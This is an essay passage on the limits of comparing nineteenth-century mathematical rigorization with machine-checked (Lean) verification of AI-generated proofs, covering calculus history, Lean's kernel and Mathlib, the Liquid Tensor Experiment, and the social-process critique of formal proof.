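# Limits of Mathematical Rigorization as an Analogy for Verifying AI-Generated Work

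## What rigorization was and how machine-checked proof works

Mathematicians made their standards of proof much stricter during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a change known as rigorization. They replaced loose ideas of infinity and continuity with exact definitions, agreed on axioms, and worked out what a proof would look like if its author spelled out every step. People now cite rigorization as a precedent in arguments about how to check the work of AI systems.

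On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that, according to *The Industrialization of Noise* by the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), claim full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), and many of the manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Calculus may offer a precedent, in which a stricter standard made powerful but doubtful results trustworthy. Whether it does depends on what happened in the nineteenth century and on what exactly a computer checks in a proof.

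### Calculus before its foundations

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, a set of methods for finding rates of change and areas, in the late seventeenth century. *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* (Grabiner, 1983) lists the motion of the solar system and the vibrating string among the problems that eighteenth-century mathematicians solved with these methods. Leibniz treated a rate of change as a ratio of infinitely small differences, or infinitesimals, and Newton wrote of "ultimate ratios" that vanishing quantities approach, but neither description was exact enough to support a proof.

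In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley attacked the reasoning behind calculus. To find the rate of change of y = x², a mathematician of the time took a small increment h, formed the ratio ((x + h)² − x²)/h, simplified it to 2x + h, and then let h vanish, which leaves 2x. Berkeley objected that dividing by h requires it to be nonzero, yet the last step drops h as if it were zero. The answer 2x was still correct. In Grabiner's judgement, no eighteenth-century mathematician gave Berkeley a fully adequate reply.

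Few of them worried about it, because results counted for more than foundations. Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … using a rule about polynomials. If a polynomial's constant term is 1, the sum of the reciprocals of its roots equals the coefficient of its linear term with the sign changed. Euler wrote sin x as an infinite series, divided by x and substituted u for x², which gave the equation 1 − u/6 + u²/120 − … = 0. Its roots are π², 4π², 9π² and so on, the squares of the nonzero values at which sin x is zero. So 1/6 equals 1/π² + 1/(4π²) + 1/(9π²) + …, and multiplying by π² gives π²/6 as the sum of the original series. The value is right, though Euler had no justification for applying a rule about finite polynomials to an infinite one.

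Grabiner argues that eighteenth-century mathematicians were usually right, partly because they worked with well-behaved functions and partly because the best of them had a deep feel for when their methods could be trusted. Her history therefore gives little support to the idea that errors forced the reform. She gives weight to other pressures, including Berkeley's criticism and a sense late in the century that the old methods were yielding fewer new results. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and his colleagues made the foundations of calculus a prize question of the Berlin Academy in 1784. Mathematicians also increasingly earned their living by teaching, which required them to explain the basic concepts.

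New mathematical objects added to the unease. In 1822 Joseph Fourier, who was studying heat, wrote functions as infinite sums of sine waves. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford describe his derivation as ingenious but shaky. Infinite sums can do things that finite sums cannot. For example, every term of sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − … is a smooth wave, but the total climbs in a straight line, jumps down, and climbs again. Karl Weierstrass later produced an unbroken curve with no tangent anywhere. According to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital*, scientists had managed for 150 years by learning when calculus was safe to use, but such examples made intuition itself look suspect.

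### Definitions made of inequalities

The repair came through definitions. In an 1821 book based on his lectures at the École Polytechnique in Paris, Augustin-Louis Cauchy defined a limit in words, as a fixed value that the values of a variable approach until they differ from it by as little as one likes. In his proofs he translated the words into inequalities, and Weierstrass gave the version that students still learn. A function f has the limit L at a point a if, for every positive number ε, however small, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of a but not equal to a. The definition uses only ordinary numbers and comparisons of their size, with no infinitely small or vanishing quantities.

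This resolves Berkeley's objection. For every h other than zero, the ratio for x² equals 2x + h, so it differs from 2x by exactly h. For any positive ε, every nonzero h smaller than ε in size keeps the ratio within ε of 2x. The limit is therefore 2x, and finding it never requires dividing by zero or discarding a quantity.

Cauchy treated infinite sums in the same way. A series has the sum S if, for any ε, all the partial sums beyond some point lie within ε of S. Using this definition, he proved Euler's result by calculating how far the partial sums are from π²/6. He defined a continuous function as one in which a shrinking change in x brings a shrinking change in f(x). Continuity matters because, as *The Return of Rigor to Mathematics* notes, many of the fundamental theorems of calculus apply only to continuous functions. Niels Abel was similarly careful with series, asking for which values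 of x a series has a sum before calculating with it. Lagrange had thought of functions as formulas, each with its own power series, but later analysts broadened the idea to any rule that assigns one value to each input.

Cauchy's wording did not distinguish a condition that holds at each point from one that holds uniformly across an interval, a confusion that took later mathematicians decades to clear up. He also assumed without proof that the number line has no holes. Some historians question the neat line of descent from Cauchy to Weierstrass. *Who Gave you the Cauchy-Weierstrass Tale?* (2011) argues against reading Weierstrass's ideas back into Cauchy, and follows a parallel tradition in which infinitesimals remained part of analysis.

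Not everyone welcomed the result. The physicist Oliver Heaviside complained in 1899 that "the wet blankets of the rigorists" cooled enthusiasm. According to Quanta Magazine, the compromise was to keep the careful definitions and also develop frameworks in which scientists could calculate freely with infinity and infinitesimals. David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the next generation, defended this order of events in 1905, writing that science first finds comfortable rooms to wander in, then shores up its foundations when they show signs of giving way.

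Mathematicians then settled on ZFC, the standard list of axioms for set theory (the theory of collections), from which they can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. Logicians built formal systems, which are symbolic languages with fixed rules for deriving one statement from another.

Yet mathematicians went on writing proofs for one another. Even a proof by Weierstrass, with its strict definitions, is an informal proof, meaning an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that is meant to convince trained readers who can supply what the author leaves out. Saunders Mac Lane proposed that a proof is rigorous when its author has written it out, or could write it out, as a sequence of inferences from the ZFC axioms. The philosopher Hamami (2019) argues in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* that this standard is too demanding, since proofs in ordinary practice depart so far from it. Mac Lane's standard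 depends heavily on whether an author could write out such a sequence, but for most of the twentieth century hardly anybody tried.

### What a formal proof is

A formal proof is a list of statements in a symbolic language. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) restates a definition he credits to Hilbert, in which each statement must either be an axiom or be a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Suppose the axioms include P, "P implies Q" and "Q implies R". Then the following list is a formal proof of R: P; P implies Q; Q; Q implies R; R. A person or a program can check it line by line without knowing what the letters mean.

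To Nesterov's knowledge, no mathematician has ever tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly follow this definition. Writing such proofs is too tedious. The textbook proof that √2 is irrational takes a few lines: if √2 = m/n in lowest terms, then m² = 2n², so m is even, which makes n even too, and the fraction was not in lowest terms. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025) points out that such a proof doesn't explain why one can choose m and n so that they are not both even, or why a whole number that is not of the form 2k must be of the form 2k + 1. With the help of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, he expanded the argument into fully explicit steps, which took 140 lines of Lean.

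Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, date from the 1960s. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research, is the one most used in AI mathematics. Its users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, instead of starting from the axioms each time. In March 2026, Mathlib held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors, according to *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). Maintainers vet all additions. The library includes the theorem that √2 is irrational, so a user who needs that fact can cite it in one line.

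The library still has large gaps. Kontorovich wrote in September 2025 that he could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, let alone prove them, and Quanta Magazine reported in March 2026 that writing and vetting a formalization usually takes months. AI is changing how long this takes through autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Freer and Subramanian mention a project on the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions that merged a single AI-generated contribution of more than 50,000 lines in February 2026.

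### One small theorem, from statement to acceptance

Freer and Subramanian use a theorem that nobody doubts: if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. In Lean it reads as follows.

```lean
theorem and_swap_term {p q : Prop} (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The top line is the formal statement. The part in braces introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q, and the part in parentheses introduces an assumed proof of "p and q", named h. The claim, "q and p", follows the last colon. The lower line is the proof. `h.right` extracts a proof of q from h, and `h.left` extracts a proof of p. `And.intro` combines them, in that order, into a proof of "q and p".

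Lean treats every proposition as a type and a proof of the proposition as an object of that type, much as 3 is an object of the type "natural number". To check a proof, the kernel, the small part of Lean that users have to trust, works out the object's type and compares it with the claim in the theorem's statement. In the example, h has type p ∧ q, so `h.right` has type q and `h.left` has type p, and `And.intro` combines them into an object of type q ∧ p. This type matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the object would have type p ∧ q, and the kernel would reject the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, identifies this comparison as the step that decides whether a purported proof of P really proves P.

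Most users build proofs indirectly, with commands called tactics. For this theorem, the command `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and p, and the commands `exact h.right` and `exact h.left` close them. Lean runs the commands, assembles the same proof object as before, and passes it to the kernel. A tactic may be badly written or may run an enormous search using an AI model. Because the kernel checks only the finished object, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the whole, according to Lean's documentation.

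The design depends on the kernel being small. According to Freer and Subramanian, the reference version has about 8,000 lines of code, few enough for other programmers to write independent replacements. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) presents one, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original. A second checker guards against soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false.

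A theorem also rests on its axioms, and Lean will list them on request. The list for `and_swap_term` is empty. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. Quotient soundness lets a user merge objects that count as equivalent. For example, mathematicians can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers, with (3, 1) and (5, 3) both standing for 2. Choice supplies an element of any nonempty collection without specifying which one. Any other axiom on the list needs a closer look. For instance, Lean users can leave a hole in a proof by typing `sorry`, and the hole then appears among the axioms. Lean's reference manual recommends checking the list, because the editor shows check marks even when a theorem depends on an earlier result with a hole in it.

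The kernel's input is the claim, the proof object, and the definitions and earlier results they refer to. The theorem's name must be new but otherwise has no effect, so the same two lines would pass under the name `riemann_hypothesis`. Comments, the accompanying article and the author's reputation are not part of the input. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended, so it accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement.

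### The generator–verifier gap

The generator–verifier gap is the difference between how hard a piece of work is to produce and how hard it is to check. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take longer than anyone is able to wait, but multiplying them to check the answer takes an instant. When checking is far easier than producing, it hardly matters who or what produced the work. But if checking is nearly as hard, a low-cost producer has drawbacks as well as benefits, because its output still takes a lot of effort to check.

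Kontorovich asks his readers to imagine an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day with informal proofs, 99 of them entirely correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the flawed one, and checking a research paper may not be much easier than writing one. Raising the accuracy to 99.99 per cent would not help, since he still could not tell which theorems were safe to build on. He would rather have a system that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formal proof, provided he could read the formal statements well enough to see that they were the ones he wanted.

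The argument proves a little too much, because it would also apply to the human literature, which contains errors and which mathematicians already build on. Kontorovich answers that readers of human papers have clues, such as the quality of the exposition and the handling of awkward cases, whereas 100 papers a day from a single source would all look alike. That seems right about the clues, but the conclusion is less clearly right, because a field could decide to tolerate a known and very small error rate. It could not, however, read everything. If an expert needed one week for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, a single reader would take about fourteen years. DeMillo and Lipton expect the volume of work to exceed the finite supply of human attention. Trombetti (2026) makes the same point in a section of *ProofForum* headed "Generation is not verification", and proposes a public forum where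 mathematicians would examine AI-generated results.

Formal proof widens the gap again because a program checks the steps. A person or an AI system still has to write the formal version, and a person has to read the statement.

### The comparison, claim by claim

The case for treating rigorization as a guide to AI-generated work pairs a few historical claims with claims about the present, and each pair has a weak point.

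1. Errors accumulate. Loose methods served analysts well until they met series and curves that the methods could not handle, and AI systems now produce arguments that look right and sometimes are not. Grabiner's account already weakens the historical half, since the errors were few. The larger trouble is speed. Nearly two centuries separate Newton's calculus from Weierstrass's definitions, whereas OpenAI's manuscripts arrived in one day, and Friedman objects in Proofs and Prompts that the problems counted as solved before other mathematicians had any chance to verify the solutions.

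2. Standards tighten. Nineteenth-century mathematicians came to demand exact definitions, and the equivalent demand on AI systems is for formal proof. But the producer has changed. Cauchy and Weierstrass imposed the new standard on their own work and taught it to students, who reasoned differently afterwards. Kontorovich quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the contrast: a human author believes that the paper is true, and a language model's paper comes from something that aims at the plausible.

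3. The new standard settles doubts. An analyst equipped with ε and δ could decide whether an argument held, and so can a kernel. They are very different tools, however. A reader who works through an inequality usually learns why the theorem is true, and a kernel returns a bare acceptance. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief basically an appeal to authority, which he can replace only by studying the proof himself.

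4. Trust returns. Later mathematicians could build on analysis without reopening its foundations, and the hope is that people will be able to rely on AI output in the same way once it has passed a check. That depends on the kind of work. A check needs a specification, a precise statement of what the work must satisfy, and for a theorem the formal statement is the specification. Programmers can sometimes write one for part of a program. A literature review or a piece of medical advice normally has none, and a kernel then has nothing to compare the work with.

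## The case that machine-checked proof continues the history

Many people who build and use proof assistants see them as the latest stage of rigorization. They argue that mathematicians have struggled to trust their own results before, and regained that trust by making their reasoning explicit. Formal logic then showed that an author could, in principle, spell out any accepted proof down to the axioms, and proof assistants now let people do so in practice. Because a program checks the proof, it does not matter who or what wrote it.

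### From logic to software

Trust still lags behind results in parts of mathematics. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) reports that important papers now routinely exceed a hundred pages and that refereeing a complex one regularly takes years. Reviewers had trouble with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, partly because it relied on so much computation. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (Avigad, 2023) recounts that Hales responded by formalizing the proof, and that his team corrected hundreds of small errors and one major one. Kontorovich applies the point to AI by calculating that if a language model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, a proof with 1,000 independent steps will be entirely correct about 0.004 per cent of the time.

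But these examples come from the longest and most intricate proofs. Aravind Asok, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, told Quanta Magazine that the literature contains a great many errors but that mathematics is still "remarkably robust".

Cauchy and Weierstrass restored trust with exact definitions, but they still wrote their proofs in prose. Fully explicit proof came separately, from logic. Ernst Zermelo published axioms for set theory in 1908, and Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead soon set out another system in *Principia Mathematica*. Kurt Gödel began his 1931 paper by observing that these systems captured every method of proof then in use. He then proved that any such system, if consistent, leaves some questions about whole numbers unsettled. Avigad finds the opening observation almost as striking as the theorems. Gödel's result limits what a system can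 prove, but it doesn't prevent mathematicians from spelling out the proofs they already have.

For decades hardly anyone tried to formalize mathematics. The three volumes of *Principia* never got past elementary arithmetic, as *Mathematics and language* (2015) notes. Proof assistants made formalization more practical by keeping track of definitions, notation and earlier results. Leonardo de Moura started the Lean project in 2013 to combine proofs guided by a person with automatic proof search, according to slides from the nonprofit he co-founded to develop Lean. Through his Xena Project at Imperial College London, Kevin Buzzard recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates a year to type the standard curriculum into Lean, and by 2023 it compiled, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). That paper describes Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, as the twenty-first century's answer to *Principia*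 and ranks a proof that compiles against it at least as high as the most severe peer review.

Mathematicians can already check a proof by machine before referees finish reviewing it. Thomas Bloom proved that any set of whole numbers with positive density contains finitely many members whose reciprocals add up to one. In 2022 he and Bhavik Mehta checked the proof in Lean while a journal was still reviewing the paper. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) lists five major benefits of formal mathematics, but says that their promise has gone largely unrealized because so few practitioners use it.

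Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, wrote in Asterisk that mathematicians working with a proof checker do not have to trust one another, or even fully understand one another's work. The same applies when the collaborator is a program. For *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), a mathematician directed an AI system that wrote all the Lean. The code had to compile, contain no holes and use only Lean's standard axioms, just as a human author's would. *Accelerating mathematics*, a post from Buzzard's Xena Project, says that with Lean "the LLM can no longer lie to you". The mathematician in the Vlasov project still had to judge whether each statement was the intended one. Within that limit the claim is sound, for a student's exercise as much as for the November 2026 AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

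### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The best-known test of these ideas began because Peter Scholze, a Fields Medalist at the University of Bonn, was not fully sure of his own proof. He and Dustin Clausen were working on a replacement for topological spaces, the objects mathematicians use to study continuity, which combine badly with algebra. For example, take two copies of the real numbers, one with the usual notion of closeness and one in which no number is near any other. The map from the second copy to the first that sends each number to itself is continuous and matches the numbers one to one. Ordinary algebra therefore cannot distinguish the copies, although they are different spaces. Scholze and Clausen's replacement, condensed sets, expresses the difference in a form that algebra can handle.

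The theory worked well for some number systems but not, at first, for the real numbers. Scholze found a proof that closed this gap in July 2019. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), he worked on it from Monday to Friday, almost entirely in his head, and finished before the weekend because he doubted that he could rebuild the argument afterward. He did not write it down until November.

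A year later, in *Liquid tensor experiment*, a post on Buzzard's blog, Scholze challenged users of proof assistants to formalize the theorem. He thought it might be his most important result, and being 99.9 per cent sure was not enough. Other mathematicians would use it as a black box, so a mistake could stay hidden. He suspected nobody else had dared to look at the details, since every study group he knew of had stopped short of them. He also knew he could be persuasive when he was wrong. Some top mathematicians had once accepted his proof of another conjecture, but the proof turned out to contain a fatal mistake. So well before AI systems wrote mathematics, a respected author and a convincing argument had not been enough to guarantee a correct proof.

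Johan Commelin, then a postdoctoral researcher at Freiburg, worried that he might spend two years on the check only to hear that everyone already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. He asked Scholze to vouch publicly for the importance of the work, and Scholze did so in the post. Commelin and Adam Topaz then led about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists in the check. They divided the proof into small statements, which Commelin posted on a discussion board for volunteers to choose from. Scholze answered their questions throughout.

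On May 29, 2021, after almost six months, Lean accepted the part of the proof that had worried Scholze most. The whole theorem took until July 14, 2022. Much of the extra year went into adding the algebra Lean needed to state the final theorem, according to the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update. When Commelin (2022) announced the result, a colleague counted about 91,000 lines of code, including 2,360 definitions and 3,400 lemmas. The proof had needed only minor corrections. Peter Woit of Columbia University wrote in *Various Math Items* that he had suspected a clever plot to get people to check the proof by hand while they prepared it for a computer, but that it looked like he was wrong.

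The team also found a simpler argument. Scholze's version relied on Breen–Deligne resolutions, which break a group down into more manageable pieces. Proving that they exist takes results from stable homotopy theory, an advanced branch of topology that Lean's library did not cover. The team therefore listed only the properties of the resolutions that the proof used, and Commelin realized that a completely explicit construction has those properties too, so the proof no longer needed stable homotopy theory. One construction that would work is Mac Lane's, and using it required a new lemma that, to the Lean community's knowledge, had not appeared in the literature.

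Scholze also learned why his argument worked. When the volunteers had to formalize a lemma from convex geometry, he saw that the key move was to turn a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about integers. He had also found it impossible to keep all the objects in his "RAM". Lean made this easier because, after checking a lemma, it keeps only the fact that the lemma holds. Contributors could therefore work on one piece without keeping the others in mind, and according to the Lean slides they simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

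Other projects have yielded ideas in the same way. Georges Gonthier's formalization of the four color theorem led him to describe flat maps using a structure called a hypermap, which Hales then found useful for the Kepler conjecture. But Avigad raises the obvious objection that anyone who spends long enough with a piece of mathematics will understand it better, with or without a computer. He answers that formalization makes people go back over their proofs and revise them.

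That answer attributes the benefit to the work people do, so it may not apply to proofs that AI systems write. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, filled a gap in one of Kontorovich's projects with a proof that even an expert could barely follow. Kontorovich did not mind, because he already knew the result was true and only wanted Lean to accept it. The proof was as certain as Scholze's, but nobody learned anything about the zeta function from it. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is strong evidence that formalizing by hand can produce ideas, but much weaker evidence that a machine-written formal proof will.

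### Rigor when it was needed

Critics of formalizing everything appeal to the same history. They say that nineteenth-century mathematicians tightened their standards to deal with particular problems, and that doing so had drawbacks.

Hilbert can be cited on both sides. In 1899 he published axioms for geometry that were meant to hold whatever the words in them stood for, so that, in a remark attributed to him, one could say tables, chairs and beer glasses instead of points, lines and planes. Kontorovich names him as an early visionary of proof assistants. Yet in 1905 Hilbert defended waiting, saying that science strengthens its foundations only when they show signs of giving way. He denied that this was a weakness and called it "the right and healthy path of development". Quanta Magazine makes the related point that Weierstrass and his colleagues wanted only to answer specific questions about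 functions, and that analysis and set theory grew out of that work without a master plan. The campaign to put all of mathematics into Lean, by contrast, follows a master plan, and the foundations of most of the mathematics it covers show no sign of giving way.

Heaviside's 1899 complaint about the rigorists concerned lost enthusiasm. The historian Jesper Lützen adds that analysis became more rigorous and general but less simple and elegant, and that it moved away from intuition. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, is harsher about the period that followed. He writes that paradoxes and badly behaved functions gave mathematics "an anxiety attack", and that it "responded by trying to mechanize itself". He takes up Henri Poincaré's objection to Hilbert's geometry, that a chain of deductions leaves out where the first statements came from and why anyone cares about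 them.

Critics most often cite Bourbaki, a secret society of mathematicians formed in France in the mid-1930s. The First World War had killed many of the country's young researchers, and its universities taught from outdated material. Bourbaki set out to write one modern textbook and eventually produced more than 40 volumes. Its members favoured the most general statements and mostly left out examples and the intuition behind the proofs.

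Bourbaki's abstract style spread almost everywhere, and it suited some subjects better than others. Combinatorics and graph theory, which are concrete and visual, had low status for decades at most prestigious institutions in the United States and parts of Europe, but they flourished in Hungary, where Bourbaki had little influence. Asok also points to algebraic geometry, where a strongly geometric Italian school faded as Bourbaki's influence grew. He thinks mathematics lost some of its cultural diversity as a result. But the Italian school also made many errors, and algebraic geometry became more reliable. Patrick Massot of Paris-Saclay University defends the abstract style because he thinks it forces people to see what really makes an argument work. The size of the loss is a matter of judgement, since we can't know how mathematics would have developed without Bourbaki. The episode shows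 that a standard of writing can change which subjects people take seriously, even when nobody intends it.

### One library and one language

Lean could repeat the effect on a larger scale, because its users share one library and its definitions. Earlier attempts to avoid a single authority did not get far. In 1994 the QED Manifesto proposed a computer library of all mathematics, but its supporters soon argued over which definitions and frameworks to use and could not agree on a programming language. Stephanie Dick, a historian at Simon Fraser University, told Quanta Magazine that everybody loves the idea in principle, "but in practice, it's a nightmare". *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) still treated QED as a dream that proof assistants might one day fulfil.

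The Lean community avoided QED's fate by giving a small group of users the final word on what goes into Mathlib. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the process has worked and been largely democratic, but she is troubled that it must end in one decision even when several are reasonable.

The definition of a limit is an example of such a decision. Weierstrass's version, with ε and δ, covers one kind of convergence. Analysts use many kinds, and writing separate theorems for every combination would be unmanageable, so Mathlib defines them all at once through a more abstract notion, the filter. Kontorovich would still teach beginners the older definition first, and he reports that friends who are experts in a field have looked at Mathlib's treatment of it and understood nothing. Lean also works well for number theory and algebraic geometry, but less well for graph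 theory and category theory.

Dick's larger worry is that mathematicians will drift, without noticing, towards whatever is easy to formalize. She found a precedent in her study of AURA, an early theorem-proving program at Argonne National Laboratory. The mathematicians who used it learned less about their problems than about how the program behaved. Venkatesh gives the example of an elaborate theory that he and a co-author built to find out whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but they would not have developed it if a machine could have settled the question. Asok does not want any one mode of mathematics to dominate. Avigad, who is not a sceptic, also writes that "too much uniformity may not be a good thing".

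AI may add to the pressure. A 2025 award citation described Lean as the de facto choice for AI systems that do mathematical reasoning. Independent kernels don't reduce this pressure, because they all check the same language and, in practice, the same library.

### The reply

Defenders of formalization have a good argument that it is needed. Hilbert wanted foundations reinforced when they could no longer support the growth of mathematics, and OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in one day added a great deal to it. Scholze's case also shows why waiting for problems to appear can be a mistake. He asked for a machine check of his theorem before it had any real applications, because he expected later users to rely on it without examining the proof. Asok proposes instead that mathematicians write less, though he admits that their incentives encourage them to write more, and his proposal would not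 restrain an AI company.

This justifies checking new and doubtful results, which is a smaller task than formalizing everything. The two tasks overlap because a user can state a new theorem in Lean only if the library has the definitions it uses, and *Accelerating mathematics* reports that hundreds of modern definitions are still missing. But the need for particular definitions is no reason to formalize a textbook proof that nobody doubts.

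The objection that formalization takes too much time is quickly weakening. Formalizing Scholze's theorem took a team of specialists a year and a half. Skuse reports in *The Mathematician's Essay* that in early 2026 Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., finished formalizing a proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions in five days, after mathematicians had made significant progress. It then autonomously formalized the harder proof for 24 dimensions in two weeks.

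The answer to the worry about uniformity is less convincing. Kontorovich expects formal proof to spread without coercion, as the typesetting system LaTeX did, once working formally is quicker than working on paper. In late 2025 he guessed that it was still 10 to 100 times slower. But Bourbaki's style also spread without coercion, so voluntary adoption does not prevent narrowing. A better reply is that people can revise Mathlib. Quanta describes how changing one definition can break the proofs that rely on it, which makes revision sound difficult. Avigad sees an advantage in the same feature, because Lean shows at once which later results a change affects. It can also flag theorems that a new result makes more general, and no one could do either for fifty years of printed papers. Riehl would like mathematicians to use several proof assistants, though she is unsure how practical this is. In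 2023 Avigad described moving results between systems as manual work. If AI systems take over that work, Riehl's proposal will look more realistic.

Two parts of the case for continuity therefore hold. Proof assistants do in practice what logicians showed was possible, and they check the steps of a proof regardless of who wrote it. But the historical parallel is looser than its supporters suggest, because nineteenth-century analysts regained their confidence without any formal proofs.

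Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, published a solution in 1952 to a problem of Gauss's about number systems. Mathematicians disregarded it until after his death, when they found that it was essentially valid. Venkatesh attributes the neglect to imprecisions in an older book that Heegner relied on, his position as an outsider, and perhaps the book's explicit style, which had gone out of fashion. A kernel's verdict would not have depended on his job or on fashion. But Heegner's argument used a set of functions that modern textbooks mostly leave out, and he could have submitted it to a kernel only if someone had thought those functions worth defining.

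## The case that proof is a human exchange no checker replaces

Heegner's proof was essentially valid when he published it, but it contributed nothing while mathematicians ignored it. Critics of machine-checked proof start from this difference between a valid argument and an accepted one. They hold that people come to trust a theorem by arguing about it with one another, and that checking by a program cannot replace those arguments.

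### How a theorem comes to be believed

The best-known version of this view appears in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). In the 1970s, some computer scientists hoped to prove programs correct with long chains of formal logic, on the model of mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that mathematicians do not work that way.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a proof as a message. A mathematician who finds one explains it to colleagues and writes it up if they find it interesting and believable. Drafts circulate and referees read the paper before it reaches a wider audience. The paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems every year, and adds that only a tiny fraction came to be understood and believed by any sizable group.

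Readers who believe a proof restate it in their own terms, which produces new versions of the theorem and new proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a law about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty. Others generalize the theorem, use it in larger proofs, or apply the proof's method in another field. Hardly anyone understood forcing, the technique Paul Cohen used in 1964 to prove a theorem in set theory, until others connected it with more familiar ideas in logic. Each new use also tests the theorem, since a false one is likely to eventually conflict with other results.

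De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody can bear to read a formal verification, so nobody restates it, generalizes it or borrows from it, and people must believe it blindly or not at all. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line program and gets back a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED".

One of their own stories counts against their view. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes the ways of wrapping spheres around a space. They exchanged proofs, and each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, but neither could. Then a third group produced a proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese withdrew to think again. The exchange had not found the error, so the mathematicians had to rely on two groups agreeing against one. If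 anyone had been able to write the proofs out formally, a kernel would have rejected at least one of them.

The paper's forecasts have also held up poorly. It held that fully automatic verifiers were out of the question and that no verifier would ever approve a complex real program. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) cites verified compilers, hardware components and parts of operating systems, and explains what was wrong with the paper's argument about the length of formal proofs. The 1979 paper had quoted an estimate of about two thousand pages for a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, and called the length of a deduction from first principles nearly inconceivable. But a checker does not need the proof unrolled down to the axioms, because a proof can cite lemmas that the checker has already accepted. The computer scientist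 Leslie Lamport replied at the time, in a *Letter to the Editor*, that the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification. That still seems fair, because the paper's description of how mathematicians come to believe theorems does not depend on its forecasts.

### The objections restated for AI

In November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI released its manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton restated the argument, applying it to mathematics itself. They raised three objections, about definitions, checkers and usefulness.

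Before a program can check a proof, somebody has to turn the conjecture into a formal statement, and nothing in the proof shows that the statement is the right one. One example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where the letters count vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Euler had convex solids in mind, but no definition available in 1750 excluded a solid shaped like a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, or a cube with a hollow inside, for which it is 4. Mathematicians spent another hundred years on counterexamples and argument before they had a rigorous definition.

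The objection is sound against anyone who thinks a certificate settles everything, but it doesn't favour prose, since Euler's informal proof had the same fault. Asperti and colleagues quote the sensible reply that the computer scientist W. D. Maurer gave in 1979: a proof of correctness has a formal step and an informal step, and neither is valid without the other. People still have to do the informal step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) accordingly treats Lean code as an important signal that needs some tests first if an AI system wrote it.

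The objection to checkers is that a verifier is itself software, and it depends on a compiler, an operating system and the software beneath them. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust it, because the tools that build it may be corrupt. They add that a single false lemma in a shared library could let a user prove anything, because any statement can be derived from a contradiction.

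They then suppose that the statement and the checker are both perfect, and ask "So what?" In their view, a proof is valuable because other people can use its techniques elsewhere, and a kernel reports only one bit, verified or not. They consider a manuscript effectively useless if a graduate student can learn no new way of thinking from it, and they say an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all".

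### A prover and a skeptic

DeMillo and Lipton say more about what a machine proof lacks than about why a proof should need a second person. The philosopher Dutilh Novaes offers a reason in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015). She reconstructs a proof as a dialogue between Prover and Skeptic. Prover asks Skeptic to grant some premises, then puts forward statements that are supposed to follow. Skeptic can grant a premise, offer a counterexample to a step, or ask Prover to clarify a step.

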